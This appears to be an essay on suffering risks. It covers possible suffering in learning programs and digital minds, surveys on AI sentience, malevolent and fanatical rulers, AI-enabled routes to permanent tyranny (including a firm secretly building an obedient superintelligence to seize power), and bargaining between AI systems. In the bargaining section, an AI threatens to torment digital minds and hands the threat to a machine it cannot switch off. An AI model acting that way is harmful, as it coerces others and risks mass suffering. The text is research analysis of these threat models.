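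Animal research gives some idea of what scientists do once they accept that their subjects can suffer. Its standard principles are the "Three Rs": replace animals with other methods, reduce their number, and refine procedures so that they hurt less. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) proposes the same principles for research on computer programs that learn. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because scientists who follow the Three Rs still experiment on animals.

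Tomasik's example from entertainment is a shooting game whose developers trained its computer-controlled fighters by subtracting 1 from a fighter's score when it died and 0.000002 when it was wounded. He thinks programs like this matter morally only a tiny bit, but expects the question to become more serious as game characters become more lifelike. His suggested remedies include training the characters before the game goes on sale, so that during play they only apply what they have already learned, and limiting how much punishment a character can take before it faints. He worries, though, that regulation might drive inhumane games underground and make them more attractive to some players.

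Entertainment is one of the weaker candidates for an incidental s-risk, because players would lose very little if their opponents were trained in advance. Most players need an opponent that behaves convincingly, whether or not it feels anything. For the risk to arise, sentient characters would have to be cheaper to make than unfeeling ones, or developers would have to create them without noticing that they were sentient.

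### Wildlife beyond Earth

If settlers took mammals and birds to other planets, the animals could almost certainly suffer. Most would probably die young, as they do on Earth. A female frog can lay thousands of eggs in her lifetime, and in a stable population only two of her offspring, on average, survive to breed. Small creatures could matter most because of their numbers. Tomasik cites a figure of ten billion billion insects on Earth, which he found in dozens of sources but could not trace to an original calculation. The amount of suffering on a living planet therefore depends heavily on whether tadpoles and insects can feel pain.

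DiGiovanni concedes that the incentives to create biological life might be relatively weak in the long run. He expects the demand to come from people who value undisturbed nature for its own sake and wouldn't accept digital minds as a substitute. Some of them might refuse to look after the animals even if it cost nothing, because they want the wilderness left unmanaged.

Settlers would also need about a thousand new planets, each with about as much suffering as Earth, to exceed today's level of suffering by three orders of magnitude. Terraforming that many planets and stocking them with animals would be an immense project. Sending microbes would be much easier, but animals took roughly three billion years to evolve from microbes on Earth and might never appear elsewhere.

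### Does learning need pain?

Baumann infers from evolution's use of pain that learning might work better with negative signals. Shulman and Bostrom's account of why animals feel pain weakens this argument. Evolution favoured whatever helped animals reproduce, however much it hurt. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its remaining chances to breed, while no single meal or mating can gain it nearly as much. This may be why the worst pains are more intense than the best pleasures. A designer doesn't face the same constraint and could build a mind whose pleasures motivate it as strongly as torment motivates us. This would also be easier with a new mind than with a living person, who might need brain surgery and could lose part of their identity.

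That argument is for the possibility of painless minds, and it doesn't show that they would be as cheap as other minds or that developers would choose them. Shulman and Bostrom add that misery beyond anything in human experience might also be possible.

Tomasik approaches the question through *reinforcement learning*, a method that trains a program by giving it a number, called a reward, after each action. The program learns to maximize its total reward. In one standard exercise, a program balancing a pole gets 0 while the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. Adding 1 to every reward changes these values to 1 and 0. If every run lasts the same number of steps, *T*, this raises the total for every course of action by *T*, so the best course of action stays the same, as it would with any other constant. The program behaves as before, although its code no longer contains punishments. Tomasik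 finds it absurd that a minus sign could make the difference between suffering and happiness.

The result depends on runs having a fixed length. Suppose a simulated mouse in a maze gains 1 for reaching the goal, loses 1 for running into a wall and loses 0.1 for each ordinary move. If the run ends at the goal, the mouse should hurry there. Adding 0.2 to every reward makes each ordinary move earn 0.1, so with no time limit the mouse earns more by wandering forever.

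Even so, a program can learn from differences between rewards without any negative numbers, so the usefulness of "punishment" in training doesn't show that pain is useful. For the same reason, a developer who replaces punishments with rewards may have changed only the numbers, without reducing any suffering. Tomasik recommends this replacement but admits that it may not be enough.

Tomasik considers other ways to tell pain from pleasure and finds problems with each. One is that an experience is bad if the agent would rather have no experience at all. That would fit the mouse that hurries to the end of its run, but Tomasik points out that he would still feel the difference between pain and pleasure if he knew exactly when he would die. Another is that pain is whatever an agent tries to avoid. This explains why injury has to be unpleasant, since an animal that enjoyed healing would keep hurting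 itself. But the pole-balancing program behaves the same whether it is seeking a balanced pole or avoiding a fallen one. Brains may offer a clue, because they seem to have partly separate systems for seeking and avoiding. A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so a brain may need another signal for punishment, whereas a standard learning program uses a single number that can be positive or negative.

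Tomasik concludes that people should be cautious about running vast numbers of these programs, perhaps even those that use only positive rewards. Not knowing what makes a learning signal painful also affects estimates of s-risks, because nobody can work out how much a painless signal would cost.

### Will there be digital minds?

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a representative sample of 825 US adults in May 2024. They asked when an AI system would have subjective experience, which they defined to include perception as well as pleasure and pain. The researchers' median estimates were a 1 per cent chance that such a system already existed, 25 per cent by 2034 and 70 per cent by 2100. The public's medians were 5, 30 and 60 per cent respectively.

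*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 digital-minds researchers, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 7 professional forecasters. Their median estimates of the probability that the first digital mind will have arrived were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Caviola and Saad asked only about minds with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare, so these figures aren't directly comparable with those of Dreksler and colleagues. They also warn that their sample probably included too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

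These figures are opinions about a question that science can't yet answer, and both surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. Other researchers try to assess particular systems. *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of that year's work, mentions an updated method from Patrick Butlin and collaborators, who derive indicators of consciousness from scientific theories and look for them in AI systems. *Digital Consciousness Model Results and Key Takeaways* describes a model that combines leading theories, because experts disagree about which is right. Such methods can show how well a system fits the theories, but not which theory is correct. They also assess consciousness in general rather than suffering, and a conscious system might see colours without ever being in pain.

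It is also uncertain whether anyone would gain from building conscious software. *Digital Minds*, an overview of research questions, says that the designs that produce consciousness may have little or no commercial value. But some influential AI researchers have tried to make systems more capable by giving them a "global workspace", a shared channel that broadcasts selected information to the rest of the system. According to one leading theory, consciousness works this way. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, a majority of the public thought that an AI system would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge. There was no task on the list that a majority of AI researchers thought required it.

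Conscious software could still appear without any demand for it. Caviola and Saad asked people what share of digital minds humans would have created intentionally by ten years after the first one. The median answer was 37 per cent, but answers clustered near none and near all, with a smaller group near half.

The participants' median forecast was that, within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. That is about an eighth of humanity, far below the scale of an s-risk. Of the 52 who judged whether digital minds' welfare would be positive or negative on balance after ten years, 20 per cent expected it to be negative, and the median answer was slightly positive. A positive balance could still include a great deal of suffering. Some participants thought that training might be especially painful, though it would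 make up only a small part of most digital minds' existence.

### Would anyone pay to prevent the suffering?

A very rich civilisation might have to give up little to prevent suffering. Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans keeping 0.01 per cent of all resources and leaving the rest to digital minds. They think there would be so much wealth that ordinary humans might find this at least 90 per cent as desirable as keeping everything. Such a civilisation could presumably spare the resources to make its software painless. Shulman and Bostrom argue that it should prevent the mass production of misery even if this leaves humans somewhat worse off, since many moral views treat preventing it as extremely important.

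However, people who can pay aren't necessarily willing to. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, support for protecting sentient AI systems was much lower than support for protecting animals or the environment, and closer to support for protecting businesses. Support for protecting animals hasn't stopped farmers from killing tens of billions of them a year, so weaker support for digital minds is unlikely to achieve more by itself. The median respondent also wanted to be about two-thirds confident that an AI system had subjective experience before giving it any moral consideration. It would be hard to be that confident about any system with present methods. Still, 85 per cent of the public and 68 per cent of the researchers agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now, though the question didn't specify which harms the safeguards should prevent or whom they should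 protect.

Preventing suffering in digital minds might not require kindness. Some of Caviola and Saad's participants suggested that happier digital minds would be more productive, more stable or easier to sell. The painless option would then be cheaper, and employers would choose it out of self-interest. This is the reverse of the case discussed earlier, in which anxious minds work better than happy ones, and no one has evidence about which is more likely.

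80,000 Hours gives a more general reason for optimism. Agents tend to seek happiness and avoid suffering, which might keep s-risks rare. But this tendency mainly protects agents who have some power over their own lives, and hens have little such power even though they also try to avoid suffering.

Widespread decency might not be enough to prevent such suffering either. Suppose a civilisation runs 10¹⁸ digital workers, divided equally among their owners, and 99 per cent of owners pay for painless ones. The other 1 per cent would still have 10¹⁶ suffering workers, more than a million for every person alive today. The outcome depends on whether somebody can enforce a rule on every owner. Wider moral concern would make such a rule easier to pass, although promoting that concern carries its own risks.

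### Natural s-risks

Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other classes for two reasons. Nobody has observed life beyond Earth, so there is no evidence that anything like wild animal suffering is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on an astronomical scale.

DiGiovanni replies that the absence of any sign of intelligent aliens doesn't mean that there are no sentient ones. The Milky Way alone may have billions of planets that could support life. Earth's history supports his point. Animals have lived here for more than 500 million years, but humans have used radio for little more than a century, so someone who searched Earth for radio signals at a random moment in that period would almost certainly have found none. Still, DiGiovanni grants that intelligent civilisations should be more common where sentient life is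 more common, so the lack of any sign of them is at least weak evidence against his view.

The dispute depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose the galaxy has a billion habitable planets, life began on one in a thousand of them, and sentient animals evolved on one in a thousand of those. A thousand planets would then have sentient animals, which might be enough for a natural s-risk. If both fractions were one in a million instead, Earth would almost certainly be the only planet with sentient animals.

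Even if such animals exist, a civilisation able to help them might not do so. One possible reason is fear of doing accidental harm, which DiGiovanni expects to matter less as AI improves forecasting. He is much less sure that indifference will fade. People may continue to think they aren't responsible for suffering they didn't cause. But if they ignore wild animals today largely because they can't do much for them, their concern should grow with their ability to help. He thinks the obstacle most likely to last is that a civilisation might care a little but still prefer to spend its resources on itself or to leave nature alone. Humans today make little use of the ways they already have to help wild animals on Earth, such as vaccines and contraception.

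Baumann's low ranking seems right for practical purposes, even if DiGiovanni is right that sentient life may be common. Nobody will be able to reach animals on other planets for a very long time. For now, people can only make it more likely that a later civilisation will want to help.

### Checking whether a scenario is plausible

Suppose someone predicts that a company will run a trillion digital accountants, all of them in pain. This prediction first needs evidence that the programs suffer, and the programs' own statements would not be enough. Caviola and Saad's participants expected only a minority of unfeeling AI systems to claim to have experiences, and only a minority of digital minds to deny having them. But even a small share of a huge population could be a very large number of programs making false statements about their experiences.

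Factory farming shows that buyers will tolerate known suffering for the sake of low prices, but it isn't evidence that software can suffer or that painless software would cost more. Anyone making the prediction needs a separate reason for each of those claims, and a reason why nobody could impose a rule on the company. They must also explain why the company would end up with conscious accountants if accountants without consciousness can do the job.

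The predicted trillion programs would also be only about 120 times the number of people alive, which falls short of several orders of magnitude. The prediction could still describe an s-risk if the programs ran fast enough. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones, so each accountant might live through thousands of years of pain in one calendar year.

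Assessing a natural s-risk requires estimating how many planets have life, how many of those have animals that can suffer, and whether anyone could ever reach them. It also requires a reason why those who could reach them would not help. The number of habitable planets is only an upper limit on the number that have life.

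## People in power who want to cause harm

An agential s-risk requires someone with both the motive and the power to cause it. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue in four steps that such a person could well appear. First, some people have strongly malevolent traits. Second, these traits can help them gain power. Third, past dictators who had these traits did vast damage. Fourth, advanced technology could let a similar ruler do far more damage and never lose power. Most of the data concern the first step, while the later steps rest on history and on reasoning about technology that doesn't exist yet.

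### Measuring malevolence

Althaus and Baumann use the *dark tetrad*, four traits that psychologists often study together:

- *Machiavellianism* is a habit of manipulating and deceiving people for one's own ends, with little interest in morality.
- *Narcissism* is an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- *Psychopathy* combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
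- *Sadism* is pleasure in other people's pain.

People who are high in one of the four traits tend to be high in the others. Moshagen and colleagues (2018) explain this by a single *dark factor of personality*, or D, much as psychologists use general intelligence to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. People high in D pursue their own interests in ways that harm others, and have beliefs that justify doing so. People can have D and each of the four traits to different degrees.

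Researchers mostly measure these traits by asking people about themselves. In Moshagen's 16-item questionnaire, people rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In a public dataset of answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17 per cent agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if they had to go to hell with them, and about 21 per cent said they would take a punch if someone they disliked got two. Single answers like these are weak evidence, since some people answer carelessly or enjoy sounding tough. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would average 4. On the researchers' website, only about 3 per cent of people score that high or higher.

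Estimates of how many people have a disorder depend heavily on the definition. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples totalling 11,497 adults and estimated that 4.5 per cent of the general population are psychopaths. The figure was 1.2 per cent with a checklist that gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. Trull and colleagues (2010) found narcissistic personality disorder in 6.2 per cent of 43,093 American adults, but the rate in the same sample falls to 1.0 per cent if every symptom has to cause distress or impairment. That requirement makes sense in a clinic, but here it excludes people who should be counted, because a head of government is no less dangerous if his grandiosity doesn't bother him.

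Anyone who wants power can also work out which answers look good. Behavioural data would help, but there is little of it. Experiments suggest that sadistic people care whether the victim really suffers, and that neither aggression alone nor a victim who only looks hurt is enough for them. If that is also true of future tyrants, simulated victims would not satisfy them once they knew the victims felt nothing.

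The tetrad is also a poor model of malevolence in some ways. Its four traits were grouped together partly by historical accident, their definitions overlap, and it has no separate trait for spite or vengefulness. Measures of psychopathy usually count impulsiveness, which is more likely to lead to prison than to high office. Althaus and Baumann give the example of a widely used 20-item checklist. One group of items covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulation and lack of guilt, and the other covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and unrealistic goals. They think that someone who scores high on the first group and low on the second is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both, even though the person high on both gets a higher total. Psychologists also know least about the people most relevant here, because they tend to study psychopaths who are in prison.

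A further problem with applying the tetrad to s-risks is that only sadism involves wanting others to suffer. A ruler with only the other three traits might cause suffering as a by-product, like the psychopathic factory owner. The argument depends on there being people who are both good at gaining power and fond of cruelty. Apart from the example of past dictators, the main reason to expect such people is that the traits are correlated.

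### Do such people gain power?

Machiavellian and narcissistic people tend to want power more than others do, and there is some evidence that people with dark traits get it. Sanz-García and colleagues found a psychopathy rate of 12.9 per cent in samples of managers, executives and certain other professionals, almost three times the general rate. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a six-item measure of D to candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students, a large difference on a five-point scale, but politicians also differ from students in age and many other ways. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others.

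Dark traits also have disadvantages. Psychopathic people are more likely than others to go to prison or become homeless. Babiak and colleagues (2010) found that psychopaths in companies got poor reviews from their subordinates but did well on communication and strategic thinking. Their careers presumably depend on whether whoever decides on promotions asks the subordinates.

In a revolution or a collapsing state, people who are reluctant to betray or murder their rivals are at a serious disadvantage. Althaus and Baumann therefore expect instability to favour malevolent leaders. If the arrival of very powerful AI is chaotic, data from peaceful democracies may understate the risk of such leaders taking power.

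There is less evidence about sadism in particular. Some studies link it to a desire for dominance, but this may only reflect its overlap with the other traits. The most striking evidence comes from biographies. After a group of men plotted to kill Hitler in 1944, he had their hanging filmed. His minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler loved the film and had it shown repeatedly. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao took pleasure in watching it. These cases show that sadists can gain great power, though not how often they do.

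### Did personality cause the atrocities?

Althaus and Baumann give several reasons why the apparent link between cruel leaders and great atrocities might be misleading. Historians and journalists may look harder for signs of cruelty in a leader who killed millions. Holding power may make people crueller. Unstable conditions might produce both dictators and mass killing.

Their reply compares leaders who had similar beliefs or similar powers. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm. Juan Carlos I of Spain rose within an autocratic regime but enacted relatively benign policies. These comparisons make it plausible that a leader's personality matters when there are few checks on his power. But the sample is small and hand-picked, and Stalin's successors took over a state in which he had already killed many of his opponents.

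Some of the damage was also not agential. Althaus and Baumann's list of atrocities includes Mao's Great Leap Forward, which led to one of the deadliest famines in history. Mao wanted higher output, and starvation did nothing to achieve it, so most of that suffering was incidental by the test used earlier. His callousness may help explain the disaster, but the explanation doesn't require sadism.

The personal sadism recorded in these dictators also falls short of an s-risk because it involved relatively few victims, and one person can watch only a limited amount of torture. Nobody knows whether a powerful sadist would want suffering that he could never observe. If not, sadism alone might not lead to suffering on an astronomical scale, whereas someone who believes that billions of people deserve to suffer could want that suffering without observing it.

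### Hatred, retribution and fanaticism

Hatred and retribution, unlike sadism, don't require an unusual personality. Someone who hates another group may want to hurt its members because of who they are, but might also be satisfied if the group disappeared. Retribution rests on the moral belief that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, so someone who believes in it would object to an innocent person's pain, which a sadist can enjoy.

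Most people want retribution only for a small number of serious wrongdoers, and don't want it to last forever. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, argues that fanaticism can remove both limits. It defines fanaticism by three features: absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. The most dangerous fanatics have all three, because a Nazi who responded to evidence might change his mind, and a hateful person who refuses to use violence does much less harm.

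The essay reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met the inclusion criteria. Its authors looked for people who gave three answers together:

- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever.
- Asked separately how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, they chose "forever".
- They said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

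Between 11 and 14 per cent did so in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, and between 19 and 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion doesn't obviously explain the pattern, since most people in China are atheists or agnostics.

These figures need a lot of caution because they leave out almost two-thirds of the people surveyed, the samples were not representative, and answers to abstract questions about hell may not predict what anyone would do. Still, if only one in ten of those who said they wanted to create hell meant it, they would make up roughly 1 to 2.5 per cent of respondents. Wanting to create hell had a correlation of only 0.25 with sadism, so a test for sadism would miss many of these people. Its correlations with several questions about fanaticism were somewhat higher, between 0.26 and 0.37.

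The essay also counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest intentional mass killings since 1800, all but the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo. It attributes 69 per cent of deaths from mass violence in that period to fanatical actors. The authors assigned the motives themselves and are unsure about many of them. Because they left out accidental famines and factory farming, the count can't show that intended harm is greater than unintended harm.

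This moves the focus away from personality somewhat, but less than it may seem. Althaus and Baumann already thought in 2020 that fanatical ideologies had plausibly shaped history more than leaders' personalities. They concentrated on personality because tens of millions of people were already working against dangerous ideologies or for political stability. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats both as important and notes that the leaders of fanatical movements almost always have pronounced dark traits. Their followers, though, are often ordinary people looking for meaning and certainty. Keeping a malevolent leader out of office may achieve little if millions of people share his goals and can find someone else to lead them.

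Fanaticism could also cause suffering on a large scale, which sadism may not. The essay suggests that moral ambitions tend to grow with the available resources, while selfish ones are easier to satisfy. Most egoists would probably be content with one or two galaxies, but a fanatic may want the whole universe to follow his creed. In a LessWrong discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one of its defenders contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power or territory and have no reason to torment anyone forever. Conquerors could still threaten to cause suffering, but they would be more willing to compromise.

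### How a tyranny could last

The most totalitarian regimes of the past did not fall to protests at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance could make resistance even harder. Althaus and Baumann imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an obedient AI and can upload his mind to a computer and live forever. An AI that does what its user wants would not protect anyone from such a user.

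A leader who wants to cause harm might not need to rule the world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that fanatics who controlled 1 per cent of the accessible universe could still cause astronomical suffering. Other powers might leave them alone if attacking them were too dangerous, much as nuclear weapons help to protect North Korea today.

For concrete routes to a lasting tyranny, Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sketches five:

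- *Conquest.* China takes the lead in AI, seizes Taiwan and its chip factories, and absorbs other countries through economic pressure and war.
- *Persuasion.* A coalition of radical groups, with help from authoritarian states, gains control of key industries, spreads AI-generated propaganda and sells surveillance systems around the world.
- *Emergency powers.* Democracies build a surveillance system to stop terrorists and rogue AI, and it becomes permanent.
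- *Unemployment.* AI takes most people's jobs, and members of a rich elite begin to question the political rights of those who contribute nothing to the economy. Some states use automated police and soldiers to commit atrocities.
- *A company's seizure of power.* A firm secretly builds an obedient superintelligence, fears that a rival will do the same, and takes over the world first.

Martin's first impression is that totalitarian scenarios have low plausibility and moderate to high severity. He rates their plausibility low because totalitarian states have been rare, and he has seen no good evidence that advanced AI would give them the extreme advantage that most of these scenarios require.

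None of the five would automatically be an s-risk. In the stories about emergency powers and the company, the people who take control are trying to prevent a disaster. Their regime would cause an agential s-risk only if whoever ran it came to want suffering or found a use for it. Martin thinks takeovers by people who are already malevolent would be the most damaging kind, though not the most likely. But a regime founded by well-meaning people could be dangerous if it lasted thousands of years, because it would have many rulers and a single sadist or fanatic among them might be enough to cause an s-risk.

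In another of Martin's scenarios, which doesn't require a dictator, AI makes it much easier to radicalise people, and ideologies that glorify suffering spread better than humane ones. By the time AI has transformed the world, most people hold values that perpetuate suffering.

### Keeping such people out of power

Althaus and Baumann mainly propose developing tests of malevolence that people can't cheat, and using them to screen candidates for positions with great influence. Former colleagues could rate a candidate, although a skilled manipulator may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might be harder to fool, but would require substantial scientific progress. Researchers would also have to develop the scans by studying diagnosed psychopaths, who may not resemble those who avoid diagnosis.

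Even a good test would make many mistakes. If 30 of 1,000 candidates were dangerous, a test that detects 90 per cent of dangerous people but also flags 10 per cent of the others would flag 27 dangerous candidates and 97 harmless ones. Almost four in five of those flagged would be harmless, and three dangerous candidates would be officially cleared. A government could also use such a test to brand its opponents as psychopaths.

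Althaus and Baumann compare screening for dark traits to a top-secret security clearance, which is too intrusive for an ordinary job but acceptable when the stakes are high. They also argue that people are bad at judging character for themselves. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. A trusted test might have turned private suspicions into public knowledge. But some voters may want a ruthless leader, so screening seems more practical for appointed posts than for elected ones. It wouldn't stop someone who owns his company or takes power by force. It also wouldn't identify a kind, honest person who believes in eternal punishment.

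Genetic selection is more controversial. If parents can one day choose embryos for personality or intelligence, Althaus and Baumann would want them to avoid the most extreme dark traits. They admit that a regime might use the same methods to breed obedience, and they think it is too early to campaign for the idea.

Martin suggests that AI companies limit the power of their boards and make the use of advanced systems more transparent. He also wants them to avoid training models specifically for persuasion, and to keep the most capable models from authoritarian governments. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* favours better security against theft, controls on computing hardware and safeguards against coups that use AI. Other options include stricter background checks and paying whistleblowers' legal costs, although rewards for whistleblowing could encourage false accusations.

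Martin acknowledges that some risks call for measures that seem to conflict. Keeping powerful models secret makes them harder for terrorists to obtain, but it also leaves them in the hands of a few executives, one of whom might want to cause harm. Monitoring people to catch terrorists creates the surveillance system that becomes permanent in his story about emergency powers.

Stable democratic institutions are the broadest remedy. They give fewer opportunities to people who are willing to kill for power, and they let voters remove a bad leader. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes less than 3 per cent of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies. In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, an Indonesian doctoral student in sociology objected that the United States had supported the massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed 500,000 to 1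 million people. Another commenter pointed out that the Nazis rose to power in a fairly liberal society.

One of the essay's authors replied that democracies commit atrocities by evading their own safeguards, and that a free press, courts and elections help them correct their mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer democracy, but correction might come too late if a leader could use AI to make his rule permanent. Althaus and Baumann add that many people already promote democracy, so extra effort may achieve less there than in neglected areas. But 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* recommends the more neglected work on malevolence only "sometimes", because the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities.

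## Threats and conflict between AI systems

An AI system that doesn't care about suffering could still cause it as a way to pressure someone who does. Suppose it threatens to torment a trillion digital minds unless a rival gives in, and the rival refuses. Doing so would no longer gain it anything in this dispute, but the system may carry out the threat anyway, because others would ignore its next one if it backed down. It may also have handed the job to a machine it can't switch off, to make the threat believable.

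This is a *bargaining failure*, an outcome that all the parties like less than some deal they could have made. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* uses "bargaining" broadly, for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, including lawsuits, diplomacy between national AI projects and negotiations over the settlement of space. Most bargaining failures would not be s-risks. For example, two systems that cared only about making paperclips might wreck each other's factories without hurting anyone. A threat of torment is useful only if the target cares about the victims and the threatener knows it.

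### A threat game

An invented game shows when such threats pay. The numbers stand for how good or bad each outcome is for each side.

| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, and the target concedes | −2 | +2 |
| Threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out | −100 | −1 |

If the target concedes with probability *p*, a threat is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 to the threatener, which is positive when *p* is more than one third. When *p* is 90 per cent, the threatener expects to gain 1.7, while the target expects to lose 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8. Of that loss, 1.8 comes from concessions and 10 comes from the one case in ten where the target refuses.

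A target might refuse to concede because it thinks the threat is a bluff, even though it would lose much less by conceding than if the threat were carried out. Refusing makes sense if the chance that the threatener will follow through is below 2 per cent, because the expected loss is then less than the 2 it would lose by conceding. The target might also have committed itself never to give in, so as to discourage threats. If the threatener learns of this in time, it has no reason to make the threat and the target loses nothing. But if the threatener has already committed itself to carrying out the threat, both get their worst outcome.

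The threatener also needs a reason to carry out the threat, because doing so lowers its payoff by 1 and brings no direct benefit. A reputation for carrying out threats could be reason enough, since one later threat against a target that is 90 per cent likely to concede is worth 1.7, more than the threatener loses.

### Why rational parties fight

The political scientist James Fearon asked a similar question about states in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). War destroys resources, so there should usually be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100, A would win a war with 80 per cent probability, and fighting would cost each side 10. A expects to get 70 from a war and B expects to get 10. Any split that gives A between 70 and 90 is better for both. Fearon considers three reasons why they might fight anyway:

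- *Private information.* Suppose B thinks it would win half the time, so it expects 40 from a war. It won't accept less than 40 and A won't accept less than 70, but there is only 100 to share. They could compare what they know, except that each gains by exaggerating its strength, and a secret weapon may stop working once the other side knows about it.
- *Commitment problems.* Suppose A will be strong enough next year to win with 95 per cent probability. It offers B a share of 20 now, but next year it could take everything, because B would then expect to lose 5 by fighting. If A can't bind itself to keep the deal, B may prefer to fight now.
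- *Indivisible stakes.* Some things are hard to share, such as a throne. Fearon gives this cause less weight than the other two, because one side can usually compensate the other. They could also draw lots with odds of 80 to 20, which both would prefer to war.

Advanced AI systems might overcome some of these problems. An AI system could let a rival inspect a copy of it, which would reveal what it knows and what it has committed to do. Systems that can make binding commitments could also agree to settle a dispute by lottery and honour the result, so indivisible stakes seem the least likely of Fearon's causes to still lead to conflict.

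The other two are harder to rule out. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, accept that disclosure and credible commitments could prevent some conflicts between AGIs (artificial general intelligences, roughly systems as capable as people across most tasks). But they expect that early competition could make it risky to adopt the technology needed, and that proving a commitment may run into basic limits on computation. A rival that inspects a copy of an AGI must also establish that the copy is genuine.

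They add two causes that better disclosure and commitment wouldn't remove by themselves: a preference for conflict, such as spite, and miscoordination, in which both sides want a deal but make incompatible demands.

A greater ability to make commitments could make miscoordination worse. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of some resource. If neither can immediately check what the other has done, both may lock in the demand and discover too late that the total is 120 per cent. They could instead promise to drop the demand if it clashes with the other's. But each might make its demand unconditional anyway, in case its rival saw the promise and exploited it by demanding more.

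### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is a harmless goal that an agent deliberately adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the agent originally cared about. One example from the literature is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

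Suppose the target in the threat game treats the platinum sphere as just as bad as the torment of the digital minds, and the threatener now threatens to make the sphere instead. The target still concedes 90 per cent of the time, and when it refuses, the threatener makes the sphere and torments nobody. By the target's original values, its expected loss falls from 11.8 to 1.8. The threatener still expects to gain about 1.7, so it has no reason to object.

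Several conditions have to hold for this to work:

1. *The target must respond to both threats alike.* If it concedes to only 80 per cent of threats involving the sphere, the threatener expects 1.4 from them and will go back to threatening the minds.
2. *The threatener must believe this.* It needs some way to check how the target will respond before it chooses which threat to make.
3. *The harmless threat must be slightly cheaper to carry out.* If making the sphere costs 0.9 rather than 1, the threatener expects 1.71 and has a small reason to prefer it. DiGiovanni suggests that the target can allow a larger margin if the threatener has doubts about how it will respond.
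4. *The threatener must not want the suffering.* Someone who enjoys torment, or thinks the victims deserve it, gets nothing from a platinum sphere.
5. *The target probably has to adopt the surrogate goal before it makes other bargaining commitments.* An agent that already cares about the sphere has something to lose when someone threatens to make it, so it has no reason to become more stubborn. If the agent decides how stubborn to be first, knowing that later threats will involve a sphere it doesn't yet care about, it has nothing at stake and may take more risks. That would give the threatener a reason not to cooperate.

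DiGiovanni notes that it would be enough for the target to adopt a policy of responding to threats to make the sphere as it would to equally credible threats against the minds, without changing its values in general. If the target really hated the sphere, it might also spend resources guarding against platinum spheres when nobody had threatened to make one, and the policy avoids this side effect.

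### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. A *safe Pareto improvement*, or SPI, guarantees this no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, first published in 2021. Surrogate goals are one way to implement an SPI.

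Their main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert with oil under it. Each country chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Raising an army is better for a country whatever the other does, because an armed country can invade an unarmed one. If both demand the desert with armies, they fight a devastating war. The two parliaments leave the decision to expert commissions whose choices they can't predict.

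The SPI is a new set of instructions in which each parliament tells its commission not to raise an army, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other parliament gives the matching one. The commissions face the same choice as before, with the same payoffs, so they should make the same demands. If the old instructions would have led to war, two unarmed leaders now both claim the desert. In every other case, the result is at least as good as before.

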